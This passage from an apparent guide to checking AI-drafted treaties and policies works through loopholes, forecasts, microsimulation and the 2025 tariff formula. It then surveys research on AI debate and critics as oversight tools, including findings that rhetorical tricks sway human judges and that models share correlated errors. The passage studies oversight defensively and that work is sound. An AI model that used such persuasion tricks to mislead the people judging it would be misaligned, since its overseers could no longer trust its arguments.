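### Versions, definitions and languages

The proposed text itself needs different checks, because a treaty can rest on excellent evidence and still fail through one bad clause.

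Reviewers should compare each version with the one before. A's lawyers should run the comparison themselves, against the copy they stored after the last round, since tracked changes show only the edits their author chose to record. The comparison is especially important with an AI, which may reword a neighbouring article when asked to shorten one. The lawyers should undo any change that nobody on the team can explain.

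Next they follow every definition and cross-reference. They list each defined term and everywhere it appears, then replace the term with its definition and reread the sentence. Suppose the treaty defines "release" as water leaving the dam through any outlet. A could then meet its duty to "release 30 cubic metres per second" through the outlet that feeds its own irrigation canal, and B's farmers might get none of that water.

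The list also reveals undefined terms. South Africa's draft policy proposed a code of conduct for "AI professionals" and compensation for people affected by AI decisions. In *The Withdrawal of South Africa’s Draft Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), DLA Piper asks who would count as an "AI professional" or an "affected person", and who would pay. A policy can leave such questions to later legislation, as this one did, but the parties to a treaty should answer them before they sign.

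Two lawyers can compare language versions by each reading only one version, listing who must do what and by when, and then comparing lists. If one list assigns the repair of the river gauge to State A and the other assigns it to both states jointly, the versions differ, even if both read naturally. The lawyers can write both lists in the same language so that ministers can read them too.

### Looking for loopholes

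The United States charges a 25 percent tariff on imported light trucks and 2.5 percent on passenger vehicles. Ford shipped vans from Turkey with temporary rear seats, paid the lower rate, and removed the seats after the vans cleared customs. A federal appeals court ruled against Ford in 2019, and the company settled for $365 million in 2024. State B would have a harder time challenging such a trick, since two states may have no court that both accept.

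People who wrote a clause know what they meant, which makes it hard for them to see what else it allows. A separate team should therefore read the text without the explanatory note and ask how each party could comply with every word and defeat the purpose. Here is an invented clause for them to attack:

"State A shall release an average of 30 cubic metres per second in the dry season. If it does not, State B need not pay for that year."

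The people playing A soon find several loopholes. In a dry season of 150 days, A could release 90 cubic metres per second for 50 days and nothing for the other 100, which averages 30. B's fields would flood and then dry out. A could also release the full amount at the dam and divert most of it before the border, or declare that the dry season lasts only three weeks.

The second sentence is more useful to the people playing B. If the average is 29, B has received 97 percent of the water and owes nothing. The clause also doesn't specify who measures the flow, so B could report 29 regardless of the actual flow. If a broken turbine makes the target impossible, A loses the whole payment and has no financial reason to release any more water that year.

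A repaired clause might read:

"From 1 June to 28 October, State A shall ensure a daily average flow of at least 30 cubic metres per second at the jointly run border gauge. For each day of lower flow, State B may deduct one 150th of its yearly payment, multiplied by the missing share of the flow."

With a payment of 50 million, A now loses about 333,000 for each day without water and half that for each day at half the required flow. A whole season at a flow of 29 costs A 1.7 million instead of 50 million.

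The team then looks for loopholes in the revised clause. The required flow is about 2.6 million cubic metres a day, so A can keep the water for about 0.13 per cubic metre. If A's own farmers would pay 0.20, A gains by withholding it. The drafters could add that the deduction does not replace A's duty to deliver the water, and that B may go to arbitration after ten days of low flow. The daily average also allows A to release a whole day's water in a two-hour flood of 360 cubic metres per second, so the clause needs an hourly limit. The team can stop when exploiting the remaining loopholes would cost more than it brings in, or when both parties know about them and accept the risk.

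### Writing rules as code

A programmer who turns a clause into software has to decide what happens in every case, including the ones the drafters forgot. Denis Merigoux, Nicolas Chataing and Jonathan Protzenko presented a programming language for turning law into software in *Catala: A Programming Language for the Law* (2021). A lawyer and a programmer work through the text together and put the code for each article beneath its wording. Like most statutes, a Catala program sets out general rules and then exceptions to them.

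Suppose the water treaty has three rules about money:

- State B pays 50 million a year.
- In a drought year, State B pays nothing.
- In a year when State B refuses to take part in inspections, it pays 60 million.

Each rule makes sense on its own. Together they give these results:

| Drought? | B refuses inspections? | B pays |
|---|---|---|
| no | no | 50 million |
| yes | no | nothing |
| no | yes | 60 million |
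| yes | yes | nothing or 60 million |

In the last case, two exceptions apply and neither has priority. Catala stops with an error unless the exceptions have been ranked, and only the negotiators can properly decide the ranking. It also stops if no rule applies. If one rule covered flows above 30 cubic metres per second and another covered flows below 30, testing a flow of exactly 30 would reveal the gap. Three short rules are easy to check by eye, but ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 combinations.

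Merigoux and his colleagues tried Catala on real laws, including section 121 of the US tax code. That section lets people who sell their home exclude the profit from their taxable income if they owned and lived in it for at least two of the previous five years. Later subsections cap the amount at $250,000, raise the cap to $500,000 for many married couples, and deny the benefit to most people who used it for another sale in the past two years. Someone who read only the section's first sentence would get the wrong answer for a sale with a profit above the cap. Because Catala supports exceptions, the code can follow the order of the law's text.

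They also translated the rules for French family benefits into code and found a bug in the government's official implementation. This is good evidence that the method catches mistakes in software that applies a law, but weaker evidence that it improves drafts, because the bug was in the program and the law was already in force. The translation into code can also contain mistakes. If A and B attach a program to their treaty, they need a clause stating which prevails if the text and the program conflict.

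### Words that resist the method

Code handles amounts, dates and conditions well, but it can't determine what "reasonable" means. Suppose A must give "reasonable notice" before closing the dam's gates for repairs. A programmer can add a yes-or-no question, "Was the notice reasonable?", but a person still has to answer it, usually after something has gone wrong and based on facts that nobody foresaw.

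Replacing "reasonable" with "48 hours" would satisfy the programmer but create new problems. A could announce the closure at the start of a long public holiday, when B's water office is empty. If a gate cracked and had to close within three hours, A would break the treaty by closing it in time. "Reasonable" covers both situations, though the parties might dispute what it requires.

The negotiators can combine the two, for example by setting 48 hours as the minimum outside emergencies, requiring longer notice where that is reasonable, and naming an arbitrator to decide disputes. Before they sign, they can test "reasonable" the way they would test "adequate release", by having each delegation separately decide how much notice would be reasonable for a few imagined closures, such as one after a small earthquake.

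## Recalculating what a proposal would do

A treaty with genuine references and no loopholes can still turn out worse than its proposer forecast. In the water memo, the AI forecasts that joint inspection will lower the interest on the loan for State A's next dam. Reviewers can't test this by looking up a source, so they have to make their own forecast and compare it with the AI's.

### A second forecast

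Suppose A plans to borrow 800 million, and the AI expects the interest rate to fall by half a percentage point, which would save 4 million a year. A review takes four steps:

1. Fix the outcomes before reading the forecast. A's ministers list what they care about, such as the budget, electricity, water for A's own farmers and the safety of the dam. The AI's forecast covers only part of the first item.
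2. Have another team model the proposal. The team gets the proposed text without the AI's reasons or figures, and collects its own data. From past loans and calls to lenders, it expects the rate to fall by 0.1 to 0.3 points, which saves 0.8 to 2.4 million a year. It also finds a cost that the memo left out, 1.5 million a year for inspectors and their escorts.
3. Vary the assumptions. The net result ranges from a loss of 0.7 million to a gain of 0.9 million. Inspection pays for itself only if the rate falls by at least 0.19 points (1.5 ÷ 800).
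4. Compare the proposal with doing nothing and with its rivals. Without a treaty, lenders might raise A's rate, so "doing nothing" needs a forecast too. Publishing an engineering firm's safety reports might reassure them just as well for 0.5 million a year.

The team's middle estimate is a net gain of 0.1 million, compared with the AI's 4 million. Changing one assumption at a time shows that the interest rate accounts for 2.4 million of the difference and the missing cost for 1.5 million. The ministers can then ask the AI, or the official who prompted it, for evidence on the interest rate.

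Building a second model can take weeks, and a small ministry may not have the staff to do it. Calculating the break-even figure in step 3 takes much less work. It doesn't require a forecast of the interest rate, and a banker can judge whether 0.19 points is plausible.

### Testing a claim of efficiency

Some claims about a proposal can be checked with arithmetic alone. Suppose the AI recommends a complete package for the treaty, with high release, joint inspection and a payment of 100 million, and calls it efficient. The scoring table gives A 55 points and B 65. Both scores are above the parties' limits of 45, so the package looks acceptable.

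To test the word "efficient", A's officials list all 27 packages and look for one that gives one side more and the other no less. They find exactly one, with middle release, joint inspection and 50 million:

| Issue | A, AI's package | A, alternative | B, AI's package | B, alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water release | 0 | 25 | 50 | 30 |
| Inspection | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Payment | 40 | 25 | 0 | 20 |
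| Total | 55 | 65 | 65 | 65 |

The alternative is 10 points better for A and no worse for B, so the AI's claim is false. Only four of the ten packages that both sides would accept are efficient. The alternative is one of them, and the other three score 80/45, 70/50 and 50/70.

But the verdict depends on the scores. If A values the payment of 100 million at more than 50 points instead of 40, the AI's package gives A more than 65 and the objection fails. The second 50 million would then be worth more to A than the first. That is unusual but possible, for instance if A owes a creditor 100 million a year and would default if it received any less. The ministers should settle this using the scores they wrote down before they read the AI's memo.

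B's column is less certain because A had to estimate it. B's totals are exactly equal, so if high release is worth 51 points to B instead of 50, B gets one point less from the alternative than from the AI's package. A could make up for that by asking for 45 million instead of 50. If the value of money changes evenly between the steps in the table, B would then do as well as under the AI's package, and A would still have 62.5 points. With larger cuts in the payment, the objection holds until high release is worth 54 points to B.

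### How a model of seabed mining won trust

A and B may not accept each other's calculations. More than 150 countries had this problem at the UN Conference on the Law of the Sea in the 1970s, when they had to set fees for mining the deep ocean floor. Parts of the floor are covered in nodules, small lumps containing nickel, copper and cobalt. Developing countries expected large profits and wanted mining companies to pay high fees to an international authority, while industrialised countries expected modest profits and wanted low fees. There were no commercial mines, so neither side could check its forecast against actual profits.

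A computer model from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) helped break the deadlock. Lance Antrim, who helped build it, tells its history in a chapter of *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution* (Nyhart, 1985). The model grew out of a graduate thesis on how regulation would affect mining companies' investments. The model described an imaginary mine, with its ships and processing plant, and calculated its costs, revenues and rate of return. At first the team did the calculations by hand, which took more than a day. An American government agency then paid for a computer version to help plan US regulations.

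Delegates could have rejected the model because it was American. But by the time they used it, government agencies and outside experts had reviewed it, industry specialists had criticised it at a workshop, and the team had revised it and published its assumptions. Church organisations then hosted a Saturday workshop for the delegates, away from UN grounds, where the team answered questions. European mining representatives attacked the model, which helped convince developing countries that it wasn't biased towards industry. Norway's ambassador, Jens Evensen, asked the team to evaluate his proposal and used the results to revise it.

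The model changed the argument over fees by showing how each proposal would affect a mine's return and the authority's income. Developing countries cared mainly about the total payments, whenever they arrived. Companies cared most about keeping their income in the early years. For a company that discounts future money at 10 percent a year, paying 26 million in year 15 is about the same as paying 10 million in year 5 (10 × 1.1¹⁰ ≈ 26). Later payments could therefore be larger without making the mine less attractive.

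The industrialised countries began to retreat from their extreme position in early 1978. Late that year, Evensen and Tommy Koh of Singapore, who chaired the group on fees, used the model to design proposals that burdened mines much less than India's earlier proposals but still raised more money than the industrialised countries had offered. In 1979 the United States tested 14 scenarios with the model and objected that the current draft was hardest on the least profitable mines.

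The final compromise included a royalty of 2 percent, later 4 percent, and a share of mining profits that rose from 35 to as much as 70 percent for the most profitable mines. In a scenario with a poor mine, the payments came to $429 million and lowered the return from 9.8 to 8.6 percent. In the best scenario, they came to $1,964 million and lowered the return from 26.6 to 23.9 percent.

Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, examined four negotiations that used models. He argued that negotiators can leave an entrenched position without "conceding" to an opponent if they can say that a credible, independent model has "convinced" them. He had worked on the fees for the US government and then as a consultant to the MIT team, so he and Antrim both had reasons to think well of the model. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the conference's main committee on seabed mining, complained in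 1978 that such models rested on fictitious data and that delegates had become "mere spectators" at a tournament of experts.

Engo had a point about the data. Countries revised the seabed rules in 1994 and dropped these detailed payments before anyone had mined nodules commercially, so nobody found out whether the forecasts were right. The case is good evidence that an open model can help opponents agree, but little evidence of whether they agreed on the right fees. A and B could copy the procedure by jointly choosing a team to model the river, publishing the model's assumptions, and letting each side test its own proposals in it.

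### The tariff formula of April 2025

A published formula makes recalculation much easier. On 2 April 2025 President Trump announced "reciprocal" tariffs on almost every country. The Office of the US Trade Representative explained the method in USTR's *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*, and the news site RegFollower reprinted the equation:

Δτ = (*x* − *m*) ÷ (ε × φ × *m*)

Here *x* is American exports to a country, *m* is American imports from it, and Δτ is the tariff increase that would bring trade between the two into balance. The other two terms are *elasticities*, which measure how strongly one thing responds to another. φ is the *pass-through*, the percentage by which prices rise for each 1 percent of tariff. ε is the percentage by which imports change when their price rises by 1 percent. The office set φ at 0.25 and ε at 4, although it had defined ε as negative, and ε has to be −4 for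 the formula to produce a positive tariff.

Suppose the United States imports $100 million from a country and exports $50 million to it. The formula gives a tariff of −50 ÷ (−4 × 0.25 × 100), or 50 percent. The two elasticities, −4 and 0.25, multiply to −1, so the result is the deficit divided by imports. The White House halved the formula's results, which makes the tariff in this example 25 percent, and set a minimum of 10 percent for every country.

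Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, found a mistake in the 0.25 figure. Their *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025) explains that the figure describes how tariffs affected retail prices, whereas ε measures how demand responds to import prices. The study that the trade office cited had found that import prices rose by almost as much as the tariff. Brent Neiman, who co-wrote it, put this pass-through at about 95 percent in The Salt Lake Tribune's *The Trump White House cited my research to justify tariffs* (2025), and said the administration should divide its results by four.

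Replacing 0.25 with 0.945 would lower Vietnam's announced tariff from 46 percent to 12.2 percent (46 × 0.25 ÷ 0.945). Of the 57 trading partners with announced rates above 10 percent, 45 would drop to the minimum.

The White House replied that retail prices were the right choice because consumers pay them (Confino, 2025, *Trump’s tariff formula used the wrong value in its calculations*). But both elasticities have to be based on the same kind of price. With a tariff of 10 percent, import prices rise by 9.45 percent and imports fall by about 38 percent (4 × 9.45). If retail prices rise by only 2.5 percent, imports fall by about 15 percent for every 1 percent increase in the retail price. A consistent calculation with retail prices would therefore use an ε of about 15, and Vietnam's rate would again be 12.2 percent.

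The other elasticity is open to question too. The trade office's own note mentions recent evidence that ε is near 2 in the long run. Varying both figures gives four possible rates for Vietnam:

| | Pass-through of 0.25 | Pass-through of 0.945 |
|---|---|---|
| ε of 4 | 46% | 12.2% |
| ε of 2 | 92% | 24.3% |

The pass-through of 0.25 is a mistake when ε refers to import prices, so the left column is wrong. The choice between the two rates on the right depends on disputed evidence. Other inputs also affect the rates. The National Taxpayers Union noted that when The New York Times used average trade from 2020 to 2024 instead of 2024 alone, several countries' rates changed considerably.

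Correcting the tariff formula's numbers doesn't justify its aim, and a reviewer who only checked the division would miss three problems. Neiman pointed out that Americans buy more clothing from Sri Lanka than Sri Lankans buy American medicines and gas turbines, which is not a sign of unfair trade. The formula also ignores effects on other countries. For example, a tariff on Japanese car parts may increase imports from Mexico. Finally, the Tax Foundation observed that the administration seemed to use a formula for balancing trade to state what tariffs other countries charged.

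Soon after the announcement, people noticed that chatbots gave similar answers. Roberts (2025), in *Trump’s tariff formula has fancy Greek symbols. No one is sure why*, quoted a report by The Verge, a technology news site. Users had asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok for an "easy" way to solve trade deficits and put the United States on "an even playing field". The chatbots consistently suggested dividing the deficit by American imports from the other country. The Verge's own tests gave largely the same result.

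This shows that a chatbot could have produced the formula, not that one did. The users stated the goal in their question and asked for something easy, and a person in a hurry could give the same answer. They also knew what they were looking for and could reword their questions until they got it. Oren Ziv, a trade economist, told ABC News (2025) that 99 percent of his colleagues had never seen such a formula. That makes it less likely that a trade economist wrote it, but many other people could have.

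Officials have given conflicting accounts of the formula's origin. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick named the Council of Economic Advisers when he defended the formula, according to Axios' *How to read the White House's tariff formula* (2025). The council's chairman, Stephen Miran, later said that someone else in the administration had proposed it. Vietnam's corrected rate is the same whether or not that person asked a chatbot.

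### Calculating household by household

The tariff formula produces one number per country, but taxes and benefits affect each household differently. Economists therefore often use *microsimulation*, which the American economist Guy Orcutt proposed in 1957. A program calculates the taxes and benefits of each household in a survey, first under existing law and then under the proposal. It then multiplies each household's difference by the number of similar households it represents and adds up the results.

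State B's proposed help with household water tanks shows how this works. In this invented survey, four households represent 750,000, and each receives 1,000 as a tax deduction, as a credit that can't exceed its tax bill, or as a grant:

| Household | Number it represents | Tax rate | Tax bill | Deduction | Credit | Grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 40% | 20,000 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
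| 2 | 300,000 | 20% | 3,000 | 200 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 | 200,000 | 20% | 600 | 200 | 600 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 150,000 | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Total cost | | | | 140 million | 520 million | 750 million |

The table shows that 150,000 households get nothing from the credit and another 200,000 get only 600, though an AI might describe it as "up to 1,000 for every household".

The totals are calculated as if every household buys a tank. If a tenth of each group does, the credit costs 52 million. But the poorest households may buy fewer tanks because they can't pay in advance. The survey doesn't show how many households in each group would buy one, so the reviewers have to estimate this and try several values. They should also estimate how many households would have bought a tank anyway, because paying them adds to the cost without adding any tanks.

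Microsimulation is a strong check on an AI's claims about who gains and who loses, because it applies known rules to data on real households. It is less reliable for predicting how people will respond. The surveys it relies on also tend to miss the very rich and understate the benefits people receive. The European Commission maintains a public model, EUROMOD, that covers all 27 EU countries, so a reviewer there doesn't need to build a model or rely on the proposer's.

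### Official reviewers

Some governments have permanent bodies that check proposals. They differ in who controls them, whether they make their own forecasts, and what happens if they object:

| Reviewer | Independence | What it does | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Congressional Budget Office (CBO) | Leaders of Congress appoint its director for four years; separate from the president's administration | Makes its own estimates of what bills would cost | Can't stop a bill, but its figures can trigger budget rules |
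| UK Regulatory Policy Committee | Outside experts appointed by ministers | Rates the evidence in departments' assessments | Can publish a critical opinion, but ministers can proceed |
| EU Regulatory Scrutiny Board | Part of the European Commission; officials and outside recruits | Reviews the Commission's draft impact assessments | A negative opinion normally sends the assessment back |

The Congressional Budget Office comes closest to recalculating a proposal, because it doesn't start from the proposer's forecast. Its own forecasts can still be wrong. In 2010 it predicted that 21 million people would have insurance through the new health-care exchanges in 2016, and only about half as many did. But anyone can compare its published forecasts with what happened, which is rarely possible with a forecast in an AI's memo.

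The CBO also can't control what Congress compares a bill with. It estimated that the large tax and spending law of 2025 would add about $3.4 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with existing law, under which many earlier tax cuts were about to expire. Senate Republicans instead used a baseline in which those cuts continued, so extending them appeared to cost nothing and the law appeared to reduce deficits. Before calculating a proposal's effects, reviewers should therefore write down what they assume would happen without it.

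The British committee has less influence over the outcome. In November 2024 it rated the government's assessment of its Employment Rights Bill "not fit for purpose", but the bill still became law a year later. The rating concerned the evidence, and ministers may have had good reasons for the policy. But the committee doesn't produce its own forecast, so members of parliament learned that the official figures were weak but not what better ones would be.

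The EU board has the most formal power of the three but is the least independent of the proposer. The Commission's leadership can let a proposal go ahead despite a negative opinion, or skip the impact assessment. In early 2025 it skipped the assessment for a proposal to cut companies' sustainability reporting, so the board had no assessment to review.

For the water treaty, A's parliament could combine the best features of these bodies. It could appoint the reviewers itself, require them to make their own forecast, and delay its vote until the ministers have answered the reviewers' objections in public.

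### Simulating effects with a language model

Language models make it much cheaper to compare large numbers of policies. In one approach, a model plays members of a population and answers questions as they might. *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) used a simpler version, in which one model gave ratings in place of ordinary people.

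One study covered three possible harms from AI in the media: political manipulation, unemployment and sensationalism. Members of the public had suggested measures against each harm, including 31 against political manipulation. Those 31 can be combined in any way, which makes more than two billion possible packages (2³¹), too many for any panel of people to rate.

For each package it tried, the program had a language model rewrite three short stories about the harm as if the measures were in force. OpenAI's o3-mini then rated how severe the harm was in each version and how many people it affected. The program combined the improvement with an expert estimate of cost and the public's support for the measures. It kept the best packages, mixed them, made small random changes and repeated the process.

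As a check on the model's ratings, 109 people in the United States rated 18 stories. The model's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.794 for severity, 0.707 for the number of people affected and 0.616 for plausibility, where 1 would be a perfect match. These are fairly good results for such subjective questions, but 18 stories is a small test. If each story counts as one observation, the true correlation for severity could plausibly be from about 0.5 to 0.9.

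A more serious limitation is that both the people and the model were judging stories. If a model writes a new story in which labels on AI-generated posts reduce manipulation, readers may agree that it is less alarming, but that doesn't show whether labels work. Barnett and colleagues say that they measured perceived harm, not actual harm, and that such simulations should never replace decision-makers.

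The chosen package also depended heavily on the weights. When harm, cost and public support counted equally, the program usually selected one or two measures. When only harm counted, it selected 11 on average, including some that the experts considered illegal or impossible. This is partly because the program added up the costs of the measures but averaged their public support. Every extra measure therefore raised the cost, and no package could score higher on support than the most popular measure alone. A different formula would have favoured larger packages.

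Two Claude models gave lower raw ratings than o3-mini, but the improvements from the policies did not differ significantly. This suggests the ranking doesn't depend entirely on one model, although different models can make the same errors in predicting what a policy would do.

State B could use this method to narrow 30 water-saving ideas to five that deserve proper study, but it shouldn't use the method to predict how much water they would save. To estimate that, B could try the measures in a few districts and read the meters.

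## Using other AI systems to review a proposal

Experts can take weeks to redo the calculations in one proposal, and an AI can write the next one in minutes. Suppose State A's ministry receives 40 AI-drafted papers a week, each 30 pages long, and has three reviewers who can each check 100 pages a week properly. Together they can check 300 of the 1,200 pages. A second AI can read all 1,200 overnight and suggest where the reviewers should look first.

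A second AI can also help with a single text that is too long for one person to keep in mind, such as a 400-page trade agreement in which a definition on page 12 conflicts with an annex. It saves time only if confirming its findings takes less time than reading the text. Checking 50 reported problems at ten minutes each, for example, takes more than eight hours.

A second AI's review of a proposal is far more useful when it reports specific findings that anyone can check than when it gives an overall verdict. If it reports that Article 4 of a treaty requires 30 cubic metres and Annex B requires 25, anyone can compare the two provisions. An overall verdict such as "this treaty is sound" is not an independent assessment, because it is another claim that people have to take on trust.

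### Three set-ups

The simplest arrangement uses a *critic*, an AI that lists defects for a person to confirm:

1. A reviewer gives the critic the proposed text and the documents it relies on, but not the proposer's arguments.
2. For each defect, the critic quotes the passage, explains the problem, and names the page or calculation that would prove it.
3. A person checks each finding and marks it as confirmed, rejected or undecided.
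4. The drafters fix the confirmed defects, and the critic reads the new version in a fresh conversation.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites earlier studies in which AI critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and code, although the critics sometimes invented problems. Step 3 catches invented problems but not real ones the critic missed.

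A *blind second draft* is better at revealing omissions:

1. Officials write one set of instructions, with A's priorities, red lines and source documents.
2. A second AI, which never sees the first proposal, writes its own from the same instructions.
3. A person lists the differences in substance and ignores those in wording.
4. The officials settle each difference by going back to the sources or to A's priorities.

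If the second draft cancels B's payment in a drought year and the first doesn't mention droughts, the officials have found a gap that a critic reading only the first draft might have missed. They learn less if the drafts agree, since both AIs may have made the same mistake or followed the same faulty instruction.

In a *debate*, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge:

1. The officials choose a disputed claim with two possible answers, such as whether Article 9 of the 1998 river agreement obliges A to admit observers.
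2. Each AI gets one answer to defend. Both write their opening arguments at the same time, so neither can reply to the other yet.
3. They answer each other for a fixed number of rounds and quote their sources.
4. The judge asks questions, checks the quotations and decides.

Debating a claim takes a lot of the judge's time, so debate is best kept for the few claims the decision depends on.

### What the debate experiments found

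Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed this method for questions too complicated for a person to judge directly. A debate can narrow a large question to a small one. If one side says a 300-page forecast is wrong, it has to name the faulty line, and the judge can check just that line. In theory, if both sides argue perfectly, a judge can settle much harder questions this way than by checking an answer directly.

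The first test used a program as the judge instead of a human. The judge had to identify a handwritten digit from only a few pixels of an image, while two other programs competed to convince it. The debate raised the judge's accuracy from 59.4 to 88.9 percent with six pixels, and from 48.2 to 85.2 percent with four.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had language models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. People who judged the debates were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for people who answered without help. The debaters' quotations gave the judges information they lacked. According to Elasky and colleagues, the advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves, as a ministry's reviewers usually can. The length of the debate may also matter, since *Debate Helps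 Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) notes that earlier debates of one or two turns had not significantly improved judges' accuracy.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose a subject on which people already had strong views. They recruited 68 people, half with mainstream and half with sceptical beliefs about COVID-19, to judge factual claims, such as how effective cloth masks are. In 448 sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers over three rounds, and the judge could question them. In another 448, a single GPT-4o adviser argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time.

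*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known facts about science and technology, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debaters. Each of the 507 participants took part in only one session, and about half started with a false belief about the general topic. The table shows how often the judges in the two studies were right before and after hearing the AI.

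| Judges | Debate | Single adviser | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views on COVID-19 | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% | Rahman and colleagues |
| Sceptical views on COVID-19 | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% | Rahman and colleagues |
| Non-experts on science and technology | 41.3% → 57.6% | 51.3% → 48.8% | Carro and colleagues |

Debate improved both mainstream and sceptical judges' performance by about 7 points. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that it beat the single adviser by 15.2 points among mainstream judges, but this advantage was larger than among sceptical judges mainly because the single adviser made mainstream judges perform worse. Among sceptical judges, the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant.

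The gain in the 2026 study is larger, but the judges still ended up only a little more accurate than a coin toss. The debate group also started ten points below the other group, which left it more room to improve. The percentages imply that the groups had 92 and 80 judges. With so few judges, the nine-point difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance.

Combining judges' answers worked better. When Carro and colleagues pooled the answers of several judges and gave more weight to confident answers, accuracy rose from 45.8 percent before the debates to 65.3 percent after them. Letting judges discuss their answers brought no further improvement. A ministry could therefore have three officials read the same debate, decide separately and vote.

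An AI judge would save even more time, but the results are mixed. In the same study, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 percent, but the accuracy of Gemma 3, a small model, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 percent.

Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models, each with a stronger debater and a weaker judge, on programming and logic problems. Giving the judge a critique as well as the argument from the side that had proposed the answer clearly improved its verdicts in three pairs and made no difference in two. The critique helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the result suggests starting with a critic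 and arranging a debate only if the critic's findings remain in dispute.

Evidence on policy questions is much weaker. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (2025) describes an AI that won 17 of 20 simulated policy debates against arguments written by people. Another AI chose the winners, and there was no correct answer to check its choices against, so the result shows only that the system can win debates.

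There seem to be no published experiments in which people judged AI debates about whether to adopt a policy. For now, a ministry should use debate to check the factual and legal claims in a proposal, such as what Article 9 requires, and leave the value judgements to its ministers.

### When the better arguer wins

Judges may choose whichever side argues better, and in the persuasion experiments AI out-argued even champion debaters. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with detective stories. Each of 369 people read a debate in which one AI accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: leaning on the first information presented, faulty logic, jargon or extra length.

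The tricks moved verdicts an average of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95 percent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). They worked whether that side was right or wrong. The effect may be smaller in ordinary debates, because the researchers kept only the manipulated debates that swayed at least one AI judge.

Judges were also right 63 percent of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41 percent when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, and the truthful side always spoke first in two of them and second in the other two. Some of the difference may be because the two stories in which it spoke first were easier to solve.

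The best reply to this objection is that hearing only one side is worse. In the COVID-19 study, judges who started with the right answer kept it only 49 percent of the time when a single adviser wrongly contradicted them. In a debate, the opposing debater at least has the job of pointing out the error. Persuasive skill can even help, since Khan and colleagues found that judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive. However, those debaters could quote from the story they were debating, which gave the truthful side evidence to use.

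This reply is convincing when the judge can check the evidence. In the detective experiment, people whose explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent for the others. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that the judge could take the easy precaution of writing down the strongest evidence on each side and opening its source before deciding. Liu and colleagues recommend checklists and explicit criteria, though they did not test them. A ministry can also limit the length of the arguments and have a second judge read the debate in the reverse order.

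The objection still applies to claims that nobody can check, such as a prediction of what B's government will do in ten years, because the judge has little to rely on except the quality of the arguments.

### Mistakes that two models share

Suppose a treaty contains 100 defects and each of two AI reviewers misses 20 of them. If their mistakes are independent, the second reviewer misses 20 percent of the 20 that the first one missed, so 4 defects get past both. If the second misses 60 percent of those 20, 12 get past both. The second reviewer is still worth having, but three times as many defects remain as the ministry expected when it assumed the mistakes were independent.

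In the second case, the reviewers have *correlated errors*, meaning that they tend to make mistakes on the same items. One measure of this compares how often they agree with how often they would agree by chance:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two independent reviewers who each catch 80 percent of defects would agree on 68 percent of them, either both catching or both missing the defect (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). The reviewers in the example both catch 72 of the 100 defects and both miss 12, so they agree on 84 percent. Their score is therefore (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5. Independent reviewers would score 0, and reviewers that missed exactly the same defects would score 1.

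Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps less and less. A formula in *SLMJury* (2026) implies that when *K* reviewers vote and the correlation between their errors is ρ, they are worth

*K* ÷ (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With a correlation of 0.5, three reviewers are worth 1.5 and even a hundred are worth slightly less than 2. In that study's own tests, the best panel of three AI judges was right 89.61 percent of the time and the best single judge 89.55 percent.

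*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that the errors of real models are substantially correlated. In one set of multiple-choice questions answered by 71 models, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen at random among the wrong answers. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the models' similarity, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others and would also fool people. But shared errors are a problem for a ministry that relies on two models, whatever their cause.

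In one study, more accurate models had more correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found the same trend among 130 models in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Neither study covers the models of 2026, but the trend gives no reason to expect their errors to be more independent.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested models on legal questions and found that those that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. Yet at least one of the models had the right answer to 98.4 percent of the questions. A ministry with several AI reviewers should therefore have a person look at their disagreements instead of letting the majority decide.

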